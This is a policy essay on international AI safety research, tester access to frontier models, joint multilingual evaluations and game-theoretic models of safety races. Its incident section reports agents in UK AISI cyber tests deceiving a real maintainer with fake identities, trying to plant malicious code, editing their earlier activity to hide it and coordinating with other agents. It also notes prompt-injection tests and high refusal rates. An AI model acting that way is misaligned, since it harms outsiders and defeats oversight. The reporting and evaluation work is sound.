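Resolution, a new private non-profit, is already trying to do safety research on a large scale. It uses AI to automate alignment research and combines this with theoretical work. It argues that the task needs a big organisation with a lot of computing power. Within its first couple of months it had nearly 30 staff and had raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's total, and it came from a single funder, without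 governments having to negotiate a treaty. But governments have no formal say in what Resolution studies, and despite its funding it still needs the cooperation of frontier companies, with which it plans closer partnerships.

### The institution in the "Call for Control"

The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" of September 2026 proposes a body with a different purpose. It would set standards, make verification possible, and bring governments together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists 20 countries and the European Union as signatories, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories asked members of the United Nations to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

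Each of these tasks would depend on research, though none is itself research. The declaration also calls for independent evaluators to have enough access to assess risks, and for countries in every region to have scientific expertise available to them. A research programme could help with both. The programme should probably remain separate from the body that checks compliance, because a company may be less willing to show researchers an embarrassing failure if the same organisation can report the company for breaking a rule.

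The proposed institution resembles another model that Ho and colleagues described, an organisation that sets standards and may monitor whether countries follow them. They warned that international standard-setting tends to be slow, and that countries need a reason to take part. The signatories could refuse to import AI from countries without certified rules, much as countries refuse flights from places that fail international aviation standards. This would be difficult, because a country that refused American models would lose many of the best ones available. The signatories might more realistically start by agreeing on what evidence they want from developers before their public services buy a model.

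Canada and Australia signed the declaration and support the Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain, which did not sign. Governments can therefore work together on research while they disagree about a new international authority, which is a good reason not to delay the research until one exists.

### Fitting the form to the work

Different kinds of research suit different organisations. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, aims to define safety precisely and prove what is and isn't achievable, as cryptographers do for encryption. Grants could fund most of that work, because mathematicians need time more than computing power. National institutes are well suited to testing whether a model can help to build a weapon, because they can handle secret information. A joint laboratory makes most sense for long experiments that need a large computing cluster and a permanent engineering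 team, such as repeating one company's alignment training on several companies' models.

A group of governments could start with a pooled fund and add a small laboratory later. The fund would show which teams did good work, and the laboratory could offer the best of them permanent posts. Before buying a computing cluster, the governments should sign agreements with developers on which models the laboratory will get, how soon after training, and what happens if a company or its government withdraws access. Without such agreements, they could spend $100 million on computers and still have to work mainly on open-weight models, which a university can already study with a grant.

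## Getting access to models and running joint tests

An access agreement has to settle which model testers get and how they may use it. They can use it as an ordinary customer does, work with a version whose safeguards the developer has switched off, or examine its weights and internal computations.

### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What testers can find out | What they miss | The developer's main worry |
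|---|---|---|---|
| Public app or programming interface | How often the safeguards fail or block harmless requests | What the model could do without safeguards | Testers may publish a bypass |
| Version without safeguards | Which dangerous skills the model has | How well the safeguards protect the public | Someone may steal or misuse the account |
| Weights and internal activity | How easily retraining removes refusals, and what the model leaves out of its answers | How the whole service behaves, with its filters and account bans | Someone may copy the weights |

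Suppose testers put 200 questions about biological weapons to a hosted model and get 196 refusals. The safeguards stop 98% of these questions when someone asks them plainly, but four answers are too few to judge how much the model knows. The testers then put the same questions to a version without safeguards and get 150 correct answers, which shows them how much an attacker would gain from a bypass.

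A team with the weights can also retrain the model or use a probe to look for signs that the model recognised the test. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. The developer of a hosted model could offer an intermediate level of access, such as the model's full written reasoning or the scores from the company's own probes.

Ordinary customers also cannot tell when a provider changes how it runs a model. Two providers may serve the same model with materially different abilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Testers should therefore record the provider and settings, and ask the developer to leave that version unchanged until testing ends.

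### Protecting the model and the questions

Developers want to keep their weights secret, and testers want to keep their questions secret.

A secure computing environment can protect both the developer's model and the testers' questions. Both sides first inspect the program that will run the test. They then load the encrypted model and questions onto a computer that neither side controls alone. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and issues a signed record of the program it is running. Each side releases its decryption key only if that record matches the program it inspected, and only the results they agreed to release leave the machine.

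However, testers need transcripts as well as scores. The Network tells evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failed runs, because a misread instruction or a formatting error can look like a lack of ability. A few vetted testers could read them inside the facility, with both sides checking any notes they take out. Researchers could also study a model's internals there, but they would need to write new programs as they went, and each program would need another inspection.

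### How Britain lost access and regained it

Secure facilities do not help if the developer withholds the model. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, without first giving UK AISI access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that similar American organisations did get access. It was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing. OpenAI had recently let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

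By 25 September Anthropic had declined a second time. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, the Trump administration had told both companies to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure. It is unclear whether this explains the decision on Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not give the institute a reason.

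The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* interpreted this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He credited a summit with King Charles III that brought ministers and technology executives together.

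British testers need the consent of both the US government and the company. The US government can stop a company from sharing a model, but if it lifts its objection, the company can still refuse. Personal lobbying worked this time, but a programme with less well-connected ministers might have waited longer.

Written agreements with developers, like those a joint laboratory would need, would help secure access from the companies. They could also let the institute announce which new models it has not tested, so that people don't take its silence as approval. The American government's cooperation is harder to secure. Testing jointly with an American institute might make the government less likely to object, and working on open-weight models would keep the British team in practice if access were interrupted.

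An agreement should also protect the right to publish, since an institute may hesitate to publish findings that could put its access at risk. Researchers who rely on a company's credits may hesitate too. UK AISI published an embarrassing account of Mythos 5's behaviour about a month before Anthropic withheld the next version, but there is no evidence that the two events are connected.

### When companies test each other

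Companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse.

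Exchanging tests can reveal faults that a developer's own tests miss, because a developer cannot easily tune its model to a competitor's private test. But engineers know their own models best and may get worse performance from a rival's. The 2025 exchange also came too late to affect the release of the models it covered.

### What went wrong in a British test in July 2026

UK AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. In July 2026 it compared an old range with a new one in 122 runs using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations (UK AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

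The institute had permitted two of the conditions that made this possible. It gave the agents open access to the internet so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions sometimes did the same.

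In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people files through an online transfer service. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

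The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm. The institute's security staff noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after it began, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all runs within an hour. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes the institute as saying that it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person.

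Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are weak evidence of how often the models would do this elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not independent, since some agents built on what others had left online.

UK AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment that separates the agent from other systems. But a sandbox with open internet access protected only the institute's own systems.

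Anthropic investigated four other incidents that had a different cause. An outside partner had built the tests, and Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. To look for similar cases, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found none as serious. Preventing these incidents would have required someone to check from inside the test environment that the connection was blocked. A rule that staff must justify internet access would not have prevented them.

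UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding finer controls over what an agent can reach. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans an independent review with METR, an evaluation non-profit.

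Before a joint test, partners should agree who may stop the run and who will contact any victims. Otherwise, an institute hosting a test for nine others could lose time asking for their consent while an agent is still active.

### The Network and how a joint test works

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and refocused its work on the science of evaluation. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members agreed on after meeting in San Diego that month, including that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

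The members' exercises and guidance suggest the following procedure for a joint test:

1. Agree on the question, and on what counts as a pass.
2. Choose models that every participant may examine, and fix the version, provider and settings.
3. Collect the tasks, and have native speakers adapt them and any tools the agents will use.
4. Run a few tasks to find broken tools and missing files.
5. Adjust prompts on one set of tasks, and keep a separate set for the final score.
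6. Run the test several times in a contained environment, with somebody watching.
7. Have people grade the answers before they see an automatic grader's verdicts, then compare the two.
8. Publish the methods and the uncertainty with the scores, and hold back hazardous details.

Every member except the United States took part in two large exercises in 2025 and published the results as papers in January 2026. The second exercise had two parts.

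| Test | Models | Tasks | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat in ten languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 per language | 85.1% and 73.7% acceptable answers |
| Agents: fraud and data leakage, nine languages | One large closed model, one smaller open one | 156 per language | About 46% and 23% safe |
| Agents: easier hacking tasks | Two open models | 79 | About 68% and 57% solved |
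| Agents: professional hacking tasks | The same two | 40 | About 11% and 8% solved |

A high score in the first two rows means a safer model, but in the last two it means a more capable hacker.

### Ten languages, one set of questions

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether safeguards hold when users write in languages such as Kiswahili, Telugu or Japanese. Singapore's institute led the exercise and ran the tests. Participants translated over 6,000 prompts covering violent crime, other crimes, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

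Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though all languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, where only about half of the responses in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one of the models. But on privacy, English scored about 8% below the best language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

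A second language model also graded the answers, and it disagreed with human graders most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases) and Telugu (15%). Often the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help, and the automatic grader had accepted the answer because of the warning. A programme that relied on automatic grading would therefore repeatedly miss such failures.

Some prompts also had different implications in different countries. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese answers, found that one prompt about infringing the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poetry no longer described an offence in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. Helping with that request would not have been wrong there.

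*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises how the participants divided the work. Singapore chose the tools and led the analysis, while Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section on them. The paper calls this "extractive collaboration" and finds no record that Kenya had direct access to the models or a right to repeat the test. The criticism fairly describes who made the decisions. But both models were open-weight and Singapore published the datasets, so Kenya could have repeated the test if it had had the computers and staff. Funding those might do more for its independence than a formal right to repeat the test. Kenya had somewhat more influence on the next exercise, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks and their accompanying tools.

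### Testing agents for leaks, fraud and hacking

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which agents had simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to send away private data or money. A third group had a harmless purpose but was risky to carry out, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password.

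The agents behaved safely much less often than the chat models had, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the two exercises used different models and tasks. The pass rate also depends on skill as well as safety. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused it, and on the risky tasks it also failed if it couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of attempts at harmless tasks broke down in this way.

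Weak skills can also make an agent look safe. The agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, since they often started a harmful task but finished only part of it. If that is right, the models will become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable, and a good score today would be misleading.

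The differences between languages are also hard to distinguish from chance. The closed model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. With 156 tasks in each language, this 9.7-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points by a simple calculation. Comparing the languages task by task could reduce the margin, but the exercise included only one run per model and language.

Translating tools was harder than translating questions. If translators changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool failed. For the Hindi version, Singapore replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which Indian users would recognise. Automatic graders were less reliable than in the chat test, and disagreed with human graders in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than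 the humans.

South Korea's institute also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found that this made no significant difference to safety. Larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, but one larger model did worse on fraud than its smaller version. The institute could not explain this but suspected that the automatic grader had made mistakes.

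UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave each agent ten attempts at each hacking task. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks in some attempts but not in others, so the result of a single attempt would have depended partly on luck. The first five attempts reduced the uncertainty, and the next five reduced it only slightly more. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process barely improved the results.

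Faults in the tests mattered more. One prompt called a file encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such technical faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A government could therefore mistake a low score caused by a faulty test for proof that a model cannot hack.

### How the method changes the score

Suppose an institute gives a model 100 harmful tasks. The model always carries out 10 of them, carries out another 20 half of the time, and always refuses the other 70. If the institute runs each task once, the model carries out about 20, so its safety score is about 80%. Each row below changes one part of the method but not the model.

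| Method | Harmful results counted | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| English, human graders, one attempt | 20 | 80% |
| Poor translation makes 5 of the harmful requests unclear, so the model does nothing | 15 | 85% |
| Automatic grader overlooks 6 harmful answers that begin with a warning | 14 | 86% |
| Five attempts, and one harmful result counts as a failure | 29 | 71% |

In the last row, each of the 20 uncertain tasks has a 1 in 32 chance of producing five refusals in a row, so about 19 of them fail, along with the 10 that always fail. One country could therefore report 86% and another 71% for the same model.

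Scoring a task on one attempt or on several can be valid, depending on the purpose of the test. A bank that wants to know how often its agent will misbehave needs the average over single attempts. A government worried about persistent attackers should count a task as failed if any attack attempt succeeds. The partners have to choose a measure before they see the results, and publish their choice with the score.

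### What the members agree on and what they dispute

The Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and several of its recommendations would have helped in the earlier exercises. Evaluators should use the same grading rules for every model, but may vary the prompts to see each model's best performance. They should check automatic graders against human judgements, start with small runs, and keep complete records of what the model and the grader wrote. They should also look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online.

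The members also want evaluators to adjust prompts on different questions from those they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using 2 to 5 questions for first experiments, 70 to 80% of the total for adjustments, and 20 to 30% for the score. This split suits large tests better than small ones. If evaluators use a quarter of a 156-task test for the score, they have only 39 tasks, and a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points, compared with about 8 if they used all 156.

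The document covers only automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out red-teaming of safeguards, tests of agents, tests of a model's tendencies, and uplift studies, so a safeguards programme would have to get much of what it needs from other sources. Members intend to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

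Members have not settled how much evaluators should disclose. They all accept that others should in principle be able to repeat a test, but this conflicts with the need to keep some questions and methods secret. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. Members also could not agree on how flexible a common report template should be, given how much evaluations differ.

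The hardest cases are those where a critic would need to check the withheld material. In these cases, a second institute could repeat the test in confidence and publish only whether it got the same result. The Network is well placed to arrange this because its members already work with each other's tests.

They will also have to decide whether to name the models. Vij and colleagues named both of their models but did not say which score belonged to which, and Seah and colleagues named none. Withholding these details was reasonable for exercises about methods and may have made it easier to get everyone's agreement, but it means that a hospital choosing between the two chat models cannot use the results.

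### The Paris Declaration

In November 2026 governments and companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress test results. They also recognised that the Network could help make results comparable.

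A standard format would make it much easier to see when two institutes had counted attempts differently. But the signatories did not name anyone to run or fund the repository, and they did not define "non-sensitive". Attackers as well as testers can learn from a red-teaming protocol, so the dispute over disclosure will return as soon as someone has to decide what to upload.

The promise on access is weaker because developers only agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. Anthropic signed, but could probably have withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI without breaking this promise. Developers also committed to being able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use.

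The lists of the declaration's signatories differ. The Dutch government names the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian government's list, which Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) reports, omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds the company Sakana AI and four civil-society groups, including LawZero and SaferAI. The declaration was still open for signature, which may explain the differences.

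Only four of the Network's ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) appear on either list. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Institutes can still test Chinese open-weight models without the developers' permission. They need Google's consent to test its unreleased models, and the declaration gives them no new claim to access.

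## Whether competing on safety helps: the arguments and a simple model

Competing on safety is appealing partly because companies and countries might protect the public for their own advantage. For example, a developer has more reason to let outsiders test its models if good results win it customers or influence. Whether this works depends on what companies and countries compete for, and on how the others respond when one gets ahead.

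### What a safety leader leads in

A company or country can lead by offering safer products, doing more safety research, or writing the standards that others follow. These goals differ in how much one side loses when the other leads.

One company can make its products safer without making another's less safe. If two companies each halve the number of harmful requests that get past their safeguards, the public benefits from both improvements. One company gains at the other's expense only in competing for the title of safest company and the customers it attracts.

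Any number of developers can use the same safety method, but the computers used to develop it can't do other work at the same time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. To double its safety research, the company has to take computing power from one of the other uses. In a scenario with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe, taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowered the chance to 51%. Also slowing capability research lowered it by less than one further percentage point, so a company might lead in safety research without falling behind in capability, if its customers accept worse service.

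Setting standards is the most rival of these goals, because developers cannot easily follow two conflicting rules and whoever writes the rule can suit it to their own products. Anthropic contrasts a future in which democracies set the rules for AI with one in which authoritarian governments do. Even so, everyone may be better off with one standard than with several, for example when institutes want to compare test results.

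### A race in which precautions cost speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't reduce this risk.

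A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI. The number e measures enmity, so a team does not mind who wins when e is 0 and considers losing as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

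(ε/μ) × s × e = ε/n, so s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

For example, if two companies race with μ = 0.4 and e = 0.5, each chooses s = 0.4/(0.5 × 2) = 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If one of them cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.39, its chance of winning would rise by 2.5 percentage points. Because winning is worth 0.2 more to it than losing, it would gain 0.005. But it would lose the same amount because the cut would add one percentage point of risk to the half of races it would have won anyway.

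Each company can expect a payoff of 0.3, compared with 0.75 if both took full precautions. But if both did, either could gain by cutting its precautions slightly, so a promise to be careful is unlikely to last unless something enforces it. A third company would raise the risk to 73%. With only two companies, halving the enmity between them would lower it to 20%.

As an illustration that Armstrong and colleagues did not model, suppose that safeguards research halves the speed cost of safety. The score becomes c − s/2, so cutting corners gains a company half as much speed. Both companies then choose s = 0.8, and the risk falls from 60% to 20%. Halving the cost has the same effect as doubling μ, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

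Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams take more risk when they know more about capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is, because it needs the speed it gains by skipping them. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team, so it takes fewer precautions when a competitor is close. The table applies their formulas to the same two companies.

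| What the companies know | Risk of disaster | Risk at half the speed cost (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 82% | 64% |
| Both companies' | 73% | 49% |

Making safety cheaper helps in every row, but much less when the companies know how far ahead or behind they are. The last row is probably closest to frontier developers' situation because they can compare their released models on public tests, although they may hide their newest models from each other.

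The model is greatly simplified. Each company chooses only once, a single winner takes the prize, and no customer or government can reward a company for being careful.

### How safer technology can lead to more risk

Making safety easier to achieve does not always reduce the risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) analyses states that must decide whether to use a new technology before they know how to minimise its dangers. If states are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may do less good than expected, or even do harm, because states become more willing to use them, an effect known as risk compensation.

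Suppose a company can release a cautious model with a 5% risk of disaster or a more powerful one with a 20% risk. It would earn more from the powerful model but will not accept a risk above 12%, so it releases the cautious one. A new safeguard then cuts the powerful model's risk to 10%. The company releases that model instead, and the public's risk rises from 5% to 10%. If further research reduced the powerful model's risk to 3%, the public would be safer than at the start.

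The result differs from that of the race between two companies, where the research makes precautions less burdensome and a company therefore gains less by skipping them. Here the research makes a dangerous choice less dangerous, so a company loses less by making it. A real safeguard can do both. A filter that needs little computing power slows a developer down less, but it may also lead the developer to release a model that it would otherwise have kept back.

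Safety improvements probably rarely raise total risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a related model, explains that such a rise requires restrictive assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice. People usually offset only part of a safety gain by taking more risk, as some cyclists may do when they wear helmets, though competition between AI companies could offset all of it. The gain is most secure when companies already push performance so far that going further would be prohibitively expensive, because they then have little opportunity to turn extra safety into extra performance.

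A safeguards programme could therefore ask developers what they would release if a new method worked. If they would release a more dangerous model, the programme should estimate how the total risk would change, as well as how many attacks the method stops.

### The case for competing

Businesses that buy AI have their own reasons to pay for some kinds of safety. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing firms of this kind that all buy from one AI provider. In the model, competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The provider can still invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work.

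Opponents can reply that customers pay to avoid their own losses, not those of strangers. For example, when a customer uses a model to make a sexual image of someone without their consent, the harm falls on the person depicted. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are delayed, spread over many people, or hard to trace to their source. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks.

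A reputation for safety may also bring prestige, which can attract researchers, grants and investment. It is less clear that backing a careful company makes a race safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In the model, a careful developer is one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. A very large subsidy for one developer made disaster unlikely, because that developer could win the race and still spend heavily on safety. But subsidising a developer that was only somewhat more careful than its competitors often made the race more dangerous.

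Supporters can reply that this subsidy lowered the price of all the developer's computing power, whereas funders may pay for safety work alone. Such funding would help as long as the developer did not cut its own safety budget by the same amount.

Supporters also expect competitors to copy good practice. Amodei of Anthropic argues for a "race to the top", in which a careful company builds the most powerful AI first and sets the norms for everyone else (*Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, 2026).

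Economists disagree about how much competitors would slow down if one AI company did. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If one firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, the others should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work. In Gan's (2026) model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, competitors slowed down only part of the way when one company adopted the pace that would be best for all of them together.

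In one experiment, people racing against an opponent copied both safe and unsafe behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants played in pairs. An unsafe move took a player forward 1.5 steps and a safe move only 1, but unsafe moves also raised that player's risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had made one, and more likely to switch to safe moves after their opponent had made a safe one. Players who had fallen behind chose unsafe moves more often. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference.

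The experiment is suggestive at best. The planned comparisons showed no effect, and the researchers found these patterns only when they later explored the data from the 338 players. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a company that cuts corners on safety puts other people at risk.

### The case against competing

A leading company has a reason to keep its best methods secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate publicly. Supporters can answer that a company has to publish some of its research to earn a reputation for it, and Anthropic did publish the design of its classifiers. But companies choose what to publish, and they will probably be least willing to share their failures, even though sharing them would save others from repeating them.

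Competition also rewards impressive claims, whether or not there is good evidence for them. The British government, for instance, inferred a trend from a 40-fold difference between just two systems. Companies can also choose whichever measure of attackers' effort makes them look best. Competitors and independent testers have an incentive to expose false claims, but they can do so only if they have access to the model. This incentive therefore gives little protection against exaggerated claims about a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

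A more serious worry is that a safety lead becomes a reason to race on capability. Anthropic thinks democracies are most likely to engage successfully with China on safety if they stay ahead in AI. A government that accepts this may treat every gain in capability as a contribution to safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. It may also make them reckless. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a fairly capable country that is behind may cut corners on safety if it and the leader are highly hostile to each other. In that case, the shared risk would fall if the country caught up.

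Those who favour staying ahead have two good replies. First, a large lead leaves room for precautions, as in the formula s = Δ/e, where a leader takes more care the further ahead it is. Second, a careful company cannot stop the race by leaving it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. But the formula applies to any leader, including a careless one, and it leaves out what others do while the lead is growing. Firms that race only because others do also have a reason to want a rule that binds them all, which Bueno de Mesquita thinks may explain why some AI companies call for regulation.

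Finally, some safety research, such as work on how the newest models recognise tests, requires frontier models, so a company that wants to lead in this research has a reason to build them. An institute can do this work without building a model, but only if companies give it access to theirs. Other research, such as the early work on data filtering, can start with small models.

### When competition is likely to help

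Drug companies compete fiercely, but they rarely race to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to regulators who require extensive tests before a drug goes on sale, to heavy liability for harm, and to patients and doctors who prefer medicines with a proven record. These pressures are much weaker for AI companies, and their customers struggle to judge how safe a model is.

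Competing on safety works only if somebody can observe safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that share a market in proportion to their speed, unless one of them skips precautions and is caught. Suppose the market is worth $100 million and precautions cost each company $5 million. If both take precautions, each makes $45 million. A company that skips them and works 1.5 times as fast takes 60% of the market, or $60 million, but gets nothing if caught. If its competitor is careful, a company therefore earns more on average by skipping precautions only when the chance of getting caught is below 25%. Outside testing could discourage this by raising that chance, provided that customers leave a company that fails.

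Companies may also need to see how capable their competitors are before they will restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two profit-maximising firms that continually adjust their speed of development while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The firms could restrain themselves if the risk of disaster was high enough. Restraint was harder to sustain when they could hide new capabilities for a time, because one firm could build a larger lead before the other responded.

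This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that sees a close competitor can only respond by cutting its own safety. Frontier companies release new models every few months, which gives them many chances to respond to a competitor's restraint with their own. Jensen and colleagues cite further work in which revealing capabilities usually reduced the risk, except in highly competitive races where cutting corners almost guaranteed victory.

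Competition on safety can help only if buyers or governments reward safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that companies may have a profit motive for safety if customers demand it or if the companies fear costly regulation. A government could create some of that demand by buying only models that have passed an independent test.

In Gan's model of racing companies, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety would reduce it to 53.6%, while a common limit on the share that goes to capability research would reduce it to 4.1%. The 75% figure is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. Even so, the large difference between the two policies suggests that rewarding companies for safety spending will achieve much less if they can still win the market by moving faster.

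The third condition is that findings spread. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although Bengio and colleagues report limited evidence of how well these work in the long term. A company that competes by selling the safest product loses some of its advantage when others copy its methods, but one that competes to lead in research or standards can gain, because its reputation grows with each competitor that adopts its work. A public ranking could encourage sharing by giving each company credit for the number of other developers that use its methods.

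## What companies and governments have done to lead on safety

Anthropic has presented itself as the careful company since its founding in 2021, so its record is a useful test of whether rivals copy a developer that competes on safety. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards a model would need at certain levels of ability. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to add stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

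### What the "race to the top" predicted

Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had expected the policy, as a public promise, to push its own staff to finish safeguards on time. It had also expected other companies to introduce similar policies, which might become industry standards or laws. It thought evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected governments to be ready to help by the time safeguards became too difficult for one company to build alone.

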